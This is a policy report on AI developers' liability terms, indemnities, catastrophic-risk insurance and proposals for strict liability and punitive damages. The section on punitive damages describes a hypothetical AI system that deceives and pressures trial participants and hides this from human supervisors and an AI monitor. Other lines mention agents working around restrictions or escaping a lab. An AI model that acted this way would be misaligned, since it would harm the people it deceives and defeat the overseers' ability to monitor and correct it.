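OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, offer ChatGPT "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate. They limit OpenAI's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and a free user at most $100.

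Users also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, except for small claims, and not to join class actions. They can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person.

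Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business customers, similarly limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. The limit applies even if the customer sues for negligence or strict product liability. If an online shop pays Anthropic $60,000 a year and a fault in the model closes the shop for a week, the shop could recover none of its lost profits and at most $60,000 for everything else.

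OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement had the same 12-month cap, except for gross negligence and willful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online contracts, reports that the January 2026 version keeps the cap and compulsory arbitration. According to SaaSGuard (2026), an automated contract reviewer, Google Cloud's cap is also 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services.

All four companies ask their business customers for an indemnity. OpenAI's consumer terms also require one, but only from users that are businesses or organizations.

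| Developer | Outsiders' claims the developer pays | Outsiders' claims the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Copyright and other intellectual property | Claims related to the customer's own applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Anthropic | Copyright and other intellectual property | Claims related to the customer's inputs and data, or to prohibited uses |
| Google | Copyright and other intellectual property | Claims arising from the customer's data and applications, or from prohibited uses |
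| Microsoft | Copyright and other intellectual property | Claims from any use in which a failure could kill, seriously injure or cause physical damage |

*Main indemnities in the developers' standard business terms. Exclusions apply to each.*

The 12-month cap does not apply to these indemnities at OpenAI or Anthropic. A customer that pays OpenAI $60,000 a year can usually claim no more than $60,000 from it, but could owe OpenAI millions if someone sues over an application the customer built.

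### Why do developers pay for copyright claims?

Developers began offering copyright indemnities in 2023. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic all had one by the end of that year, but that free users generally weren't covered. If an advertising agency uses a model to write a jingle and a songwriter sues the agency for copying, the developer takes over the agency's defense and pays any damages the court awards.

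The songwriter might object to the jingle itself or to the developer's use of songs as training data. Google Cloud has a separate indemnity for each type of claim, while Anthropic covers both in one clause.

The exclusions are long. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer loses its cover if it:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters or safety features;
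- modified the output, or combined it with products from other companies;
- had no right to use the material it gave the model;
- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade;
- used output that came from a third party's content.

The third exclusion could matter a lot, because few agencies publish a draft without editing it. Read literally, it removes the indemnity even if the edits had nothing to do with the copying. Anthropic's version is more favorable to customers, since it excludes a claim only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes. OpenAI's output indemnity covers companies that build on its models and its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, but doesn't mention ChatGPT Business. It also excludes test versions of its services and a feature that creates synthetic voices. The April 2026 version of Google's list of covered services (Google Cloud,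 2026) includes only generally available versions of its models, and a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* requires the customer to have paid for the service.

Microsoft attaches conditions to its copyright indemnity, much as an insurer would. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* apply to businesses that build their own applications on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. These businesses must give the model a standing instruction to avoid infringement, test the application for copied material and keep the results. If the application writes text or code, they must also turn on filters that detect protected material. They must prove they did all this before Microsoft will take on a claim, and they usually have six months to adopt any new requirement. These conditions limit moral hazard, because a customer that removes the safeguards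 also loses its protection.

According to Sumability's *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Microsoft said it made the promise because it, rather than its customers, should deal with authors' concerns. There are also commercial reasons, since a nervous legal department can block a sale and a developer that offers no indemnity looks worse than rivals that do. The promise probably also costs less than it seems, because copyright owners can sue the developer directly anyway.

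It also makes economic sense, because for most copyright claims the developer is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The developer chose the training data and can license it or filter the output, while a customer can't check a paragraph against millions of books.

### Injuries, security breaches and agents

By the same reasoning, the developer should often pay when a flaw in its model injures someone, but none of the four companies promises this in its standard terms. Microsoft goes furthest in making the customer pay instead. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, which covers its cloud services generally as well as AI, defines "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must indemnify Microsoft, without limit, for all claims from such a use, including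 claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists no revision of this clause in the year to November 15.

OpenAI's clause is less blunt but also broad. The May 2025 agreement made the customer pay for any third party's claim related to an application the customer had built. It stated no exception for faults in OpenAI's model, though a court might read one in. Anthropic asks for less, since building a permitted product does not by itself oblige a customer to indemnify it. But Anthropic's clause also covers any claim "related to" the customer's inputs, and a model's output nearly always relates to what someone typed. Neither side has to indemnify the other for claims arising from the other's fraud, willful misconduct or lawbreaking.

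OpenAI's May 2025 agreement normally bars customers from claiming indirect losses, but it allows such claims after a security breach if OpenAI failed to follow its promised security measures. Unless OpenAI was grossly negligent, the agreement still caps recovery at 12 months' fees, so a business that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million after a breach would recover at most $200,000.

OpenAI and Google both changed their terms for AI agents in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's change, which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates to September 30, makes users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them in proportion to what could go wrong. Google's terms of October 12, as ConductAtlas summarizes them, forbid customers from using agents for high-risk activities and extend the customer's indemnity to breaches that involve agents. Microsoft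 also holds customers solely responsible for any agent they create with its AI services.

Users can partly supervise an agent. Someone who gives an agent a credit card can set a spending limit and read the receipts. But people buy agents so that they don't have to watch every step, and they can't know beforehand that a model tends to work around restrictions.

### When does shifting the risk make accidents more likely?

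Suppose a hospital group builds a program for calculating drug doses on top of a frontier model. A hidden flaw in the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $40 million of injuries. The developer could remove the flaw for $10,000 a year. If injured patients could sue the developer and win, its expected liability would be $40,000 a year, so it would fix the flaw.

If the hospital group has promised to indemnify the developer and can afford to, the developer expects to pay nothing and saves nothing by fixing the flaw. If the customer is a startup with only $3 million, the developer would have to pay the other $37 million after an accident. Its expected cost is then $37,000 a year, so it fixes the flaw. An indemnity therefore weakens the developer's incentives most when the customer is rich. Hardly any customer could pay for a $50 billion catastrophe, so an indemnity would give the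 developer little protection against one.

None of this would matter if both sides knew about the flaw and could bargain. The hospital group would expect the flaw to cost it $40,000 a year, so it would pay the developer an extra $10,000 to remove it. Contracts that shift liability can even improve safety by moving a risk to whoever controls it best. For example, Microsoft can't know that one of its millions of servers is running a ventilator, but the hospital knows and can install a backup. A clause that makes the hospital pay for an outage gives it a reason to do so.

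That argument is much weaker for a flaw inside a model. The hospital can have a pharmacist check each dose, but it can't inspect the training or retrain the model, and it may not know enough to demand a lower price. Most small customers also click to accept the standard terms. Trout's point that developers are usually the least-cost avoiders for AI is strongest here.

Patients have no contract with the developer, so its cap and arbitration clause don't bind them. They can sue the developer directly but would face the obstacles to proof described in the previous section. Many would sue the hospital first, because they know who treated them. If the hospital pays $40 million and then tries to recover it from the developer, the cap would probably limit the hospital's recovery to a year's fees. A cap can therefore leave a loss with the customer even when the customer hasn't agreed to indemnify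 the developer.

### What the US government gets

Federal agencies buy the same models on different terms. Federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so a standard purchasing clause makes most open-ended promises to indemnify a supplier unenforceable. (The defense indemnities under Public Law 85-804 are an exception.)

The effect is visible in OpenAI's agreement for government customers, which the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved on April 30, 2026. It follows the May 2025 business agreement almost word for word, with these differences:

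| Term | Business agreement, May 2025 | Government agreement, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer indemnifies OpenAI | Yes | Deleted |
| Disputes | Private arbitration | Contract Disputes Act |
| Cap of 12 months' fees | Applies to negligence that injures or kills | Doesn't apply to negligence that injures or kills |
| OpenAI covers intellectual property claims | Yes | Yes, but the Justice Department keeps its right to defend the government |

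Google's public-sector contract achieves a similar result with different terms. It still includes the customer's promise to indemnify Google, but makes that promise subject to the federal clause and drops it for any public body that isn't allowed to indemnify others.

These changes show that OpenAI can sell its models without an indemnity from the customer. But in the government agreement, OpenAI doesn't promise to reimburse an agency that has to compensate members of the public for injuries, and the agency remains solely responsible for how it uses the model's output.

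### Proposals to void these clauses

Some lawmakers and campaigners want to extend similar protection to private customers. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make contract terms between developers, deployers and consumers unenforceable if they waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm caused by an AI system. The second category would probably include compulsory arbitration. Courts would have to decide whether a cap of 12 months' fees is unreasonable, and whether an indemnity owed by the customer counts as a limit on the developer's liability. If a deployer is held liable because the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill would also let the deployer seek an indemnity from the developer, though that right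 would be worth little if the developer is insolvent.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published two model bills that would limit indemnities. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) covers disasters, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, and bar forced arbitration and liability waivers. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, even when the harm isn't catastrophic. Both bills would also change the standard of liability.

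The institute argues that developers alone control a model's design, training data and testing, while the smaller companies that end up with the liability can barely test or fix the model. Pairing such a ban with any new liability law would also prevent developers from responding to stricter liability by rewriting their terms so that their largest customers pay.

A ban has drawbacks, though. If developers can't pass on the risk of dangerous uses, they may raise prices for everyone, so a company that uses AI to summarize emails would help pay for the risk created by one that uses it to calculate drug doses. They may also refuse to sell to hospitals, as suppliers of raw materials refused to sell to makers of medical implants. Customers that ignore warnings would have less to lose, unless victims can sue them too. A large bank with its own lawyers also has little need for protection from a contract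 it negotiated.

Both of the institute's bills protect customers from indemnities that benefit frontier developers, but they may not cover indemnities that benefit distributors. Microsoft, for example, sells access to models that OpenAI trained. Where Microsoft is only the distributor, it could argue that its High-Risk Use clause is still enforceable, at least to the extent that the clause protects Microsoft and not OpenAI.

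A narrower law could void the customer's indemnity only for harm caused by flaws in the model, and leave customers to pay for harm caused by uses the developer had prohibited. Anthropic's terms are already fairly close to this, apart from the loose wording about inputs. Courts would still have to separate the two causes, which could be hard when a customer uses a flawed model in a way its developer warned against.

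## Can catastrophic AI risk be insured, and would insurers make developers safer?

A company that can't shift a loss onto its customers can try to insure against it. At the end of 2026, most American businesses still have some insurance for small losses caused by AI, although insurers have started to withdraw it. Frontier developers can insure only part of the claims they already face and very little of the cost of a catastrophe.

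### What do ordinary policies cover?

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they pay for a loss that involves it as they would for any other. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout lists the policies most likely to pay. General liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage, might pay if an AI agent built into a machine hurt someone. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty professional work, might pay if an agent wrote a bug into a customer's software. Where the wording is unclear, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

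This insurance falls far short of covering a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout for any one mistake. If a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim pays at most $5 million in total, not $5 million for each lawsuit.

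Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced an optional clause that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such filings.

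Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use the exclusion. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to act on it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Some British insurers have instead written AI cover into their policies explicitly, as Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes.

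Some of the new clauses are very broad. One proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a bakery's van hits a cyclist, who alleges that the driver was following a route chosen by an AI system. The bakery's insurer might refuse to pay even if the route had nothing to do with the crash. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

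Exclusions can also leave victims uncompensated, because developers' contracts make customers bear most losses. If a small clinic's insurer excludes harm from AI, a patient harmed by the clinic's chatbot may have a good claim against a business that can't pay it.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. CFC added it to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout names several start-ups that sell such cover or help insurers price it, including Armilla AI, Testudo and his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). CSIS puts the highest coverage limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for a faulty hiring tool at a medium-sized company, but not for a frontier developer.

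### What can frontier developers insure?

OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. Semafor reported that Anthropic had to pay part of the settlement from its own funds.

Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, warns that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). The filing, dated October 26, 2026, also discloses that Anthropic has given indemnities with no cap and that insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits is becoming more expensive,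 according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies list worst cases in these filings partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so the warning isn't a forecast. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has also said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for the developers of frontier models.

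Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can make it easier to set money aside and to buy cover from reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers. But any risk the captive keeps stays within the same corporate group, so it gives no outsider a reason to check the parent's safety.

Lack of insurance matters less if developers can pay for accidents themselves. Trout asked whether they could survive a $20 billion liability, which he considers about the most any company could insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions.

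It is harder to judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay $20 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarizes press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Neither could have paid $20 billion out of profits. But Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, so Anthropic could have raised $20 billion by selling about 2 percent of the company. After a disaster, though, it would have to find buyers while its shares were losing value.

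Trout concluded that developers' inability to pay is not the main reason they might take too little care, at least for losses of up to $20 billion. Anthropic's growth since he wrote strengthens this conclusion. His conclusion is less convincing for smaller developers, or for an accident as costly as Fukushima.

Frontier AI developers have grown extremely quickly with very little insurance. CSIS argues that for many businesses, being unable to insure an activity is almost the same as being forbidden to do it, but this may be truer of a hospital or a bank than of these developers.

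### Why is AI hard to insure?

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that generative AI failed three of them and met five more only with difficulty. CSIS says two of the failures concern the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers. It describes the third inconsistently, as the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another. Insurers need to know both to set a fair premium.

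Insurers have some data on smaller AI losses. The number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Losses have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But insurers have no past claims to use in pricing coverage for an AI catastrophe.

AI may also cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, costing $10 million, and will almost never face more than 20. Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers rely on the same model, and the only danger is a hidden flaw that would harm all of them at once. The insurer's average loss is still $10 million a year, but it now has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion,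 and selling more policies to users of that model would increase the amount it could owe. Ordinary software has already caused losses of this kind. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 disabled computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

AI also changes faster than insurers can learn about it. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers misjudged ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Claims surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times before an insurer has collected a few years of claims.

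Finally, insurers may be unable to tell whether AI caused a loss. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. The insurer then can't learn about AI risk from the claim or recover its money from the developer.

None of this makes insurance impossible. Trout finds that insurers have coped fairly well with rare disasters they had anticipated, and badly with those they hadn't. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 without great trouble. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, insurers charged nothing extra for terrorism cover. Afterwards, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

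People have discussed some AI disasters for years, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so insurers could try to price them, even if the price was little better than a guess. A kind of failure that nobody has imagined would be much harder to price. No private insurer could cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it.

### How much cover could developers buy, and at what price?

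The largest liability policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear plants, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Trout estimates that even companies with several policies have no more than $20 billion of cover in total. That is at most 40 percent of the $50 billion loss in the earlier example.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risk, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He thinks the market would probably fail beyond about $500 million.

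| Type of cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Yearly premium for $100 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05 to 0.5 percent | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3 to 3 percent | $300,000 to $3 million |
| Catastrophic AI risk | 6 to 10 percent | $6 million to $10 million |

*Typical premiums for two existing kinds of insurance, and Trout's estimate for catastrophic AI risk.*

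A premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit would be fair if the insurer expected to pay out the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Insurers may think a disaster is less likely than that, since they also charge extra when they are unsure of the odds.

These estimates are informal, and AIUC, Trout's employer, could profit if the law made AI insurance compulsory. Trout says AIUC did not fund his research. He also recommends giving the business to a mutual owned by the developers rather than to start-ups like AIUC.

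### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to study what causes them. It can inspect its customers, charge the dangerous ones more and refuse to cover any that ignore its safety standards.

Fire and car insurance are the best-known cases of insurers improving safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still base their fire codes on its model rules. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist hope that insurance will reward safer practices in AI, as Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance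 did in Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. Fire and car insurers have also had a great many fires and crashes to learn from.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often fail to reduce risk. One reason is that if an insurer pays engineers to make a factory safer, a rival can then offer the factory a lower premium and take its business. Insurers may also underprice a risk to win customers, or help customers avoid liability by complying only on paper and concealing information.

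Schwarcz and Wolff find many of these failures in cyber insurance. Insurers sent companies long questionnaires about their security, but the answers often left out important details, such as whether a company had set up its encryption properly. Insurers avoided more thorough checks for fear of losing customers to less demanding rivals. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

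Insurers did require some precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login, but often lacked good evidence about which ones worked, partly because of the lawyers they supplied after a breach. These lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defenses had failed, because victims could use the record in court. This reduced what the breached company might owe, but it also prevented the insurer from learning how to stop the next attack.

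Trout reads the history of cyber insurance more favorably. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premiums that year. He blames the later surge in claims mainly on the pandemic, when millions of people began working from home on poorly protected computers. But profits show that insurers charged enough overall and limited what they covered, not that any customer became safer. Trout also acknowledges that the figures show little about how well insurers price coverage for individual companies.

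A liability insurer also has no financial reason to demand safeguards against harm that its customer would never have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a group advising California on frontier AI, arguing that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. In the earlier example of an AI agent that disables a payment network, shops lose $2 billion in sales but in most states can't recover that loss from the developer, so the developer's insurer would owe nothing.

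### When does the gain in care exceed the moral hazard?

Trout tries to explain why insurance makes some companies safer and others more careless. Without insurance, a company may take too little care because it can't pay for the worst accidents, fears falling behind its rivals or underestimates the danger. Insurance then adds moral hazard, meaning that the company takes less care because it is covered, and this effect tends to grow with the policy's limit. But the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices make the company more careful. Insurance makes the company safer only when they add more care than moral hazard removes.

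Insurance cannot improve the precautions of a company that already takes the right amount of care, because the insurer can at best undo the moral hazard its coverage created. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most where companies are now too careless. He thinks they are too careless about rare disasters that harm third parties, because pressure from customers does little to prevent those.

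Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Trout reports that insurance appears to have reduced severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, it had little benefit or even made companies more careless. AI may not resemble the severe accidents, because insurers know how to inspect a storage tank and what makes one leak, and they may not understand AI systems as well.

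Trout also expects an insurer to do more to improve safety when it specializes in one industry and has a few large customers. A monopoly helps too, because rivals can't take customers whose safety the insurer has paid to improve. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

### Two ways to make AI insurance compulsory

Developers are unlikely to buy enough catastrophe insurance voluntarily, so Trout considers two kinds of mandate:

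| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Mostly routine ones; insurers can exclude catastrophes | Specified catastrophes, which insurers can't exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Financially strong outside insurers; no captives |
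| Likely market | Several competing insurers | One industry mutual, or a pool that the government forces insurers to join |

*The two insurance mandates that Trout compares.*

Trout thinks the broad mandate would achieve very little. Insurers would compete for customers, do little research on the risk in advance and wait for claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Most of the cover would also apply to small accidents, which companies already have better reasons to avoid.

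Another cost of expanding liability insurance, Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that it often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, and companies pass the expense on through higher prices. Geistfeld is criticizing strict liability, but the same duplication would arise if a broad mandate led companies to insure many more routine injuries.

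The narrow mandate requires at least four times as much cover as Trout thinks the market would supply. If nobody sold that much, developers would have to stop work. Trout doesn't want that, so he would encourage them to form a mutual insurer, as American utilities did after Three Mile Island. If they refused, the government could compel insurers to form a pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

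The largest developers could afford the premiums. At 6 to 10 percent a year, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million annually, or 0.4 to 0.6 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Trout suggests requiring less cover from smaller developers.

Funding the mutual would be harder. If six developers each paid $200 million, it would collect $1.2 billion in its first year, too little to cover one $2 billion claim. The members would have to contribute capital at the start or promise to pay more after an accident, as reactor owners do. An AI mutual would also have only a handful of members, while the nuclear pool can spread a loss over 95 reactors. If the members all used similar training methods, one flaw could affect several of them at once.

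### Would the narrow mandate make developers safer?

In the earlier $50 billion example, the company with $10 billion skips the $200 million of safety work because halving its 1 percent yearly risk would reduce its expected losses by only $50 million. Requiring it to carry $2 billion of insurance would create no moral hazard for the $50 billion accident, because the company would still lose everything it has to the remaining $48 billion in damages. But the insurance could make the company more careless about accidents that the policy would cover in full.

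A fair premium would be $20 million a year without the safety work and $10 million with it. That raises the company's saving from $50 million to $60 million, still far less than the work costs. Even if the insurer charged $200 million and halved that for doing the work, the company would save only $150 million. A $2 billion policy is too small for the premium alone to persuade this company to do the work.

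The insurer could instead refuse to cover the company until it did the safety work, and without cover the company couldn't legally operate. That would be a powerful threat, but the insurer has little reason to make it, because the work reduces the insurer's expected claims by only $10 million a year. A mutual might be especially reluctant, because its owners would have to pay for the precautions it demanded.

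Trout could answer that members of a mutual stand to lose more than the claims they jointly pay, since a disaster at one developer might hurt them all, as Three Mile Island hurt other reactor owners. But most American utilities served separate areas, so they had little to lose by sharing what they learned. Frontier developers compete directly and may not want a mutual run by their rivals to examine their unreleased models.

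The mandate also faces Schwarcz and Wolff's objection that insurers can't tell which developers are safer. Trout replies that a regulator would have the same difficulty, since most of the expertise is inside the companies, and that a mutual could borrow their engineers. He adds that insurers can require specific precautions even if they can't price them. Such requirements help only if the precautions are known to work, and Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on which ones do for AI.

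Trout also argues that crude premiums, based on a developer's size and the uses of its models, would at least discourage companies from expanding too fast. The effect would probably be small, since even a $200 million premium would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

Compulsory insurance could also create a new lobby against liability, because an insurer saves money whenever a court or legislature reduces what its customers owe. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. He also notes that juries and judges tend to award more against insured defendants. An AI mutual might behave differently from the insurers in that study, because its owners would be AI developers, who already lobby on AI law.

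Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping its standards low. Trout prefers strict liability partly because it removes this incentive.

The last objection is that lawmakers might leave safety to insurers and neglect public regulation. Trout doesn't claim to have settled this, but he points out that private rules can lead to public ones, as when insurers lobbied the government to require airbags. The history of cyber insurance is less encouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that regulators could have begun requiring companies to report cyberattacks 20 years sooner, but assumed that insurers and other businesses would collect the data.

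An AI mandate could avoid repeating that mistake by requiring the mutual to share its incident reports and inspection results with a regulator. Congress could also create a public record of incidents without waiting for a mutual. CSIS proposes a federal database, modeled on the one pilots use to report near misses, and licensed organizations to check companies' safety claims. Insurers could use both to set better prices, and regulators could use them even if no insurer offered a $2 billion policy.

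## Should AI developers pay even when they took reasonable care?

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so the effect of an insurance mandate depends on the liability rule behind it. In the United States, people harmed by an AI system usually have to prove that a company was careless. Gabriel Weil wants the law to make frontier developers pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were. Three proposals in Congress and a model bill for the states would also make it easier to hold developers liable, though not all go as far as Weil's proposal.

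### The case for strict liability

Training and releasing a frontier model exposes other people to dangers that the developer doesn't pay for, such as the chance that it helps a terrorist build a biological weapon. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax works better than lawsuits. A government can measure each ton of carbon dioxide and estimate the damage it does, but nobody can trace a flood to one power station. Weil expects lawsuits to work better for AI. Nobody can measure how much danger a training run adds, so a government couldn't set a sensible tax rate, but people can often trace an accident to one model and one company. Tracing is easier when an AI agent escapes from a laboratory than when a criminal uses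 a model in private, because the criminal's victims may never learn that AI was involved.

Under a negligence rule, victims bear the loss from accidents that happen despite reasonable care. That loss may be large for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Following the best current practice could leave much of the danger in place.

Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care is, which they would struggle to do. A jury might otherwise have to decide whether a developer should have tested a model for another month or trained it on different data, when experts disagree about whether either would have helped. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that few precedents show how careful AI companies have to be.

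Strict liability also rewards precautions that no court would have required. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to invent a better way of monitoring its agents. Under negligence, the developer has little reason to do so, because a court is unlikely to call it careless for lacking a technique that doesn't exist yet. Under strict liability, the invention pays for itself if it prevents more than $20 million in expected damages. Weil says even his critics accept this advantage.

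A strictly liable developer would not have to pay for everything its model did. Under the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, a company that blasts rock pays if flying debris hits a house, but not if its delivery van dents a car, because the risk of denting cars is not what makes blasting dangerous. A court that applied the same limit to AI might make a developer pay when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, but not when a chatbot's recipe gives someone food poisoning. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

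### Punitive damages for disasters too large to compensate

Strict liability is much less effective when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. If a model causes a small accident that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

Suppose a model has a weakness that creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster if the model is released. The expected harm is $10 million. No company could pay $10 trillion, and after such a disaster there might be no working court to order it. But the weakness also creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm, which the developer can afford. To make the developer expect to pay $10 million for the risk of disaster, courts would have to award punitive damages of $10 billion for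 each smaller accident, which is $10 million divided by one in a thousand.

Without the punitive damages, the developer's expected liability is only $50,000, so it would not spend $1 million to fix the weakness. With them, it would spend up to about $10 million. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier also raises damages, but to make up for past injuries that injurers did not pay for, whereas Weil would charge for an injury that nobody has suffered.

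Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It divides that amount among the participants, who each receive $20 million in punitive damages.

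The $2 billion award is right only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion.

The scheme is also purely a deterrent. People hurt in the small accident receive about 200 times what they lost, and none of the money is set aside for victims of a catastrophe.

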